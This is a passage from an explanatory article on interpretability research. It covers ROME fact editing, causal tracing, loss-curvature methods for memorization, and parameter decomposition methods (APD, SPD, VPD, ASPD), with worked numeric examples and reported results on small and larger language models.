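Suppose there are two neurons and two residual channels, and the rows of W are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The key is (1, 1), so the old value is (2, 1), and the new value should be (2, 3). If C is the identity matrix, the formula adds (1, 1) to the second row, and the edited matrix turns the key (1, 1) into (2, 3). It still turns the key (1, −1) into (2, −1), because the dot product of that key with the edited one is zero. But the key (1, 0), whose dot product with the edited key is not zero, now gives (2, 1) instead of (2, 0).

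A fact with a similar key can therefore change by accident. C reduces the damage to common keys. If the first neuron is usually more active, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the formula adds (0.4, 1.6) to the second row instead. The key (1, 0) then shifts by only 0.4, but keys that rely on the second neuron shift more.

In a layer with 16,384 neurons and 4,096 residual channels, an edit like this can slightly change all 67 million weights of the matrix, although 20,480 numbers are enough to specify it. The new fact is stored in a particular pattern of small changes across the matrix, not in any single weight.

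### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens until the model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored activations from the run without noise, a few at a time, to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the activations of the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, which suggested that those layers store the model's facts.

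Peter Hase and colleagues tested this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers it identifies. They found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. Edits often succeeded in layers that tracing had not identified, and the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing result did.

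One likely reason is that an edit can succeed without changing the weights that held the old fact. It only has to add the new answer to the residual stream before later layers use it, strongly enough to outweigh the model's original output. A successful edit therefore shows that a matrix *can* hold a fact, but is weak evidence that the matrix held the original one. The tracing result may still be correct, since it measures which activations carry the answer, and these can depend on weights in many earlier layers.

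Researchers have more recently looked for whole categories of content. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Jack Merullo and colleagues looked for directions in weight space associated with text that a model recites word for word. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Weights that support a general skill have a small effect on many texts, while weights that store one passage may have a very large effect on that passage and none on others. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on each of a million texts, and another has a curvature of 1,000 on a single text and 0 on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.001, so the direction for the memorized text looks almost flat.

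When the researchers removed the directions with low average curvature, the models recited much less memorized text. They remained good at logical reasoning but got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Memorized content and general skills therefore seem to depend on partly different directions in the weights. However, the method only separates them as groups and doesn't show which direction holds which passage.

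### Writing the weights as a sum of parts

Parameter decomposition is a direct search for the hidden code. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and try to write it as a sum of simpler vectors, called components. Their example is a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They contend that one vector in weight space implements this knowledge, though the weights involved may lie in several layers. Removing that vector should change the output only on texts that use the fact. Such a vector would be very close to what Ramsey and colleagues said a network like theirs lacked.

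The neuron with mixed inputs shows what such a split looks like. Its weights are 2 and −3, and its inputs are F + L and F − L, where F is the amount of French and L the amount of legal language. The pair of weights is the sum of two components:

(2, −3) = (−0.5, −0.5) + (2.5, −2.5).

The first component contributes −0.5(F + L) − 0.5(F − L) = −F, so it responds only to French. The second contributes 5L, so it responds only to legal language. On a legal text with no French, removing the first component doesn't change the neuron's activation. The weight of 2, which had no simple description before, can now be described as 2.5 for legal language minus 0.5 for French. But this description depends on knowing both components, and 2 can be written as a sum of two numbers in infinitely many other ways.

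Attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD, chooses among the possible sums by training the components to have three properties:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the weights and the sum.
- Minimality: few components are enough for any one input. For each input, the method estimates how much every component affects the output, adds up only the most influential ones, and penalizes the difference between the output of this reduced network and that of the original.
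- Simplicity: each component uses as few directions and layers as possible. The penalty adds up |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the components in use, with p between 0 and 1, which pushes most singular values toward zero.

Each property rules out a different trivial answer. Without simplicity, for example, the whole network could count as one component, which would be perfectly faithful and use only one component per input.

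Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks whose correct decomposition they knew. The first was the toy model of superposition that produced the pentagon, where APD found a component for each feature. The component for feature 2 would contain the two weights (0.31, 0.95) in the second column of W and zeros elsewhere. The second network had to compute more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread each function over several layers. APD recovered the expected components in all three, apart from small errors. This is good evidence that weights can contain separable parts that can't be found by examining any single neuron or layer, though only for tasks that the experimenters had built from separate parts.

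### Testing parts by removing them in any combination

APD takes too much memory for a real language model, because every component is as large as the whole network. It is also sensitive to settings such as how many components to keep for each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method, SPD, that addresses both problems.

SPD uses smaller pieces, called subcomponents. Each belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction. Storing a subcomponent of a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. A fact or skill that spans several layers consists of several subcomponents, which someone has to group afterward.

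A second network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and trains everything so that the output stays the same. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with a g of 0 can take any strength from fully off to fully on and should not change the output. SPD succeeded on all of APD's toy models and on two harder ones where APD struggled.

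The random strengths matter because removing all the unneeded parts together can hide their effects. Suppose one part adds 1 to the correct answer's logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing either alone changes the output. Drori's pruned circuits had a related weakness, since a search could produce a behavior by choosing what to delete.

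Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use an even harder test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the strengths at which the supposedly unneeded parts do the most damage to the output, much as the commenter on Drori's post had suggested. A decomposition that memorizes one part for each training text would fail this test, because switching on the parts made for other texts would ruin the output.

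### A small language model taken apart

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, trained on varied text. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers, which hold about 28 million of those weights. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000, of which about 205 were necessary at a typical token.

The decomposition has about 10,000 subcomponents across 24 matrices, an average of about 415 per matrix, so a typical weight is the sum of several hundred contributions. Only about nine of the subcomponents in each matrix are needed for any one token. This reduces the number of subcomponents used per token but not the total size of the description, since writing down all 10,000 takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the weights they replace.

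The parts reproduce the model only approximately:

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss, in nats | Training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with a necessity above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at earlier points in training. With only the subcomponents marked as necessary, the model predicts as well as it did after about an eighth of its training. This version therefore lacks a good deal of what the model learned, perhaps including much of its knowledge of rare facts, which contribute little to the average loss.

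The adversarial test also found that some combinations of strengths for the parts labeled unnecessary destroy the model's output. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, and 40.2 nats after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too much to ask, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from thousands of idle parts. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people would make in practice, but they think their decomposition should be more robust than it is.

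Changing how many parts the method may use gives better evidence that the parts belong to the model. When VPD was allowed between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, it always found 6,500 to 7,000 that were active at least once in a million tokens. Transcoders that were allowed more features used nearly all of them, splitting features more and more finely. The number of parts VPD finds therefore seems to depend more on the model than on how many the experimenter allows.

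### Skills spread over heads and layers

Many of the subcomponents have roles that a person can describe. One in the second attention layer is active on "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another is active on the word "it". In a test, a language model picked the odd example out of five about as well for VPD's subcomponents as for transcoder features, once the researchers ignored cases where a subcomponent was barely necessary.

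A skill can be described compactly even when the weights behind it are widely spread. Several attention heads in that layer attend mostly to recent tokens. Most of this behavior comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent acting together, and both have weights in every head. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. Someone who studied one head at a time would see several copies of this skill, although the decomposition represents it only once.

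Predicting a closing bracket takes more parts of the model. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 54.7%. Removing one MLP subcomponent lowers this to 15.8%, removing a different one instead lowers it to 24.3%, and removing both lowers it to 4.6%. A circuit of 14 subcomponents predicts the bracket correctly when all the others are off, but it fails completely when an adversary can switch others back on. For the similar prediction after "< u", a circuit found with adversarial testing has 162 subcomponents. The small circuit includes some of the main steps, but treating it as the whole mechanism would badly underestimate how much of the model is involved.

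Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a skill by hand. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that are active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and changed the output of one to make the model more likely to produce the letter "o", for a surprised face. Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change to an MLP layer's last matrix, but it uses a direction that the decomposition had already identified as part of the skill, while ROME takes its key from a particular fact.

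The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters to make the same change. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the hand edit but the rest of the model's text more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. It still shows that someone can find a group of weights and predict mostly correctly what changing it will do.

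The case studies cover attention patterns, pronouns, brackets and emoticons. None of these is a single fact, such as the color of the sky, so the strongest form of the claim, that one vector corresponds to one fact, remains untested in a language model.

### Larger models

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that these demonstrations have reached models of about 100 million parameters. Two groups that tried VPD on single matrices of larger models had trouble with it. Yan and colleagues, whose own method splits a matrix into two sparse ones, found that unmodified VPD could not match the original model closely enough for their circuit comparisons. Both groups were comparing VPD with their own methods, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors would have.

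The other group, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), suggests a cause in *Weights Read and Write Features*. VPD judges parts mainly by the model's final output, so in a deep model the training signal has to pass back through many layers. Their method, ASPD, instead judges parts by whether they reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. It also ties each part to a feature of the activations, like those of a sparse autoencoder, and switches the part on only when that feature is active.

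They decomposed one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. In the odd-one-out test on Gemma, the judge was right 62% of the time for ASPD's parts but only 20% of the time for VPD's, no better than guessing. VPD's parts also overlapped far more in the tokens that activated them. In GPT-2 Small, ASPD recovered parts of a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. The model uses this circuit to complete a sentence about two people with the name that has appeared only once. The agreement is a useful check because ASPD had no information about the circuit.

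These parts are easier to read but less closely tied to the stored weights. ASPD doesn't require that the parts add up to the original matrix or that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. A set of parts can imitate what a matrix does on ordinary text without being the matrix's actual components. They also decomposed only a small part of the 8-billion-weight model.

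### Weights that serve two purposes without adding them up

Olah and colleagues object to the assumption that a network's weights are a sum of parts, one for each thing it does. Their counterexample is the network described earlier, which stores two features with opposite signs. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4. They suggest that sharing may sometimes work more like taking the larger of two weights than adding them.

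A decomposition that follows VPD's rules can't separate the two uses. Suppose the weight is split into 1 + 1, with one part for each feature. When only the first feature is present, removing the other part leaves a weight of 1, so the network no longer doubles anything. Splitting it into 2 + 2 − 2 doesn't help, because switching on only one of the two extra parts gives a weight of 4 or 0. The only remaining option is a single part with a weight of 2, which both features need.

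The same thing happens when features overlap only partly. Suppose a network has to double all five features of the pentagon in two dimensions. Multiplying both dimensions by 2 does this. But if a separate rank-one part doubled each feature along its own arrow, the five parts added together would multiply everything by 5. Shrinking the parts until they add up to the right matrix leaves each one multiplying its own feature by only 0.8. The remaining 1.2 comes from the parts for the other features, so none of those parts can be removed.

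Bushnaq and colleagues met a similar problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations gave a strongly positive or a strongly negative reading. They responded with a penalty that is lower for two rarely needed subcomponents than for one frequently needed subcomponent. In simplified form, the penalty for a subcomponent needed on n tokens is n × log₂(1 + n). The penalty is then about 9,970 for one subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens, and about 8,970 in total for two needed on 500 tokens each.

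This penalty helps when a rank-one matrix is the sum of two simpler ones needed for different inputs. It can't help with the weight of 2, because no suitable sum exists. ASPD could represent that case with two parts of weight 2, each switched on by a different feature, but only because its parts don't have to add up to the stored weight.

The objection is less damaging if a part only has to be easy to describe. The weight of 2 doubles whatever is stored in that dimension, and this one rule is simpler than five separate rules for the five features. The objection is more serious for the idea that each fact has its own vector. If two facts share weights in this way, removing the part used for one also damages the other, and the model has no separate vector for either.
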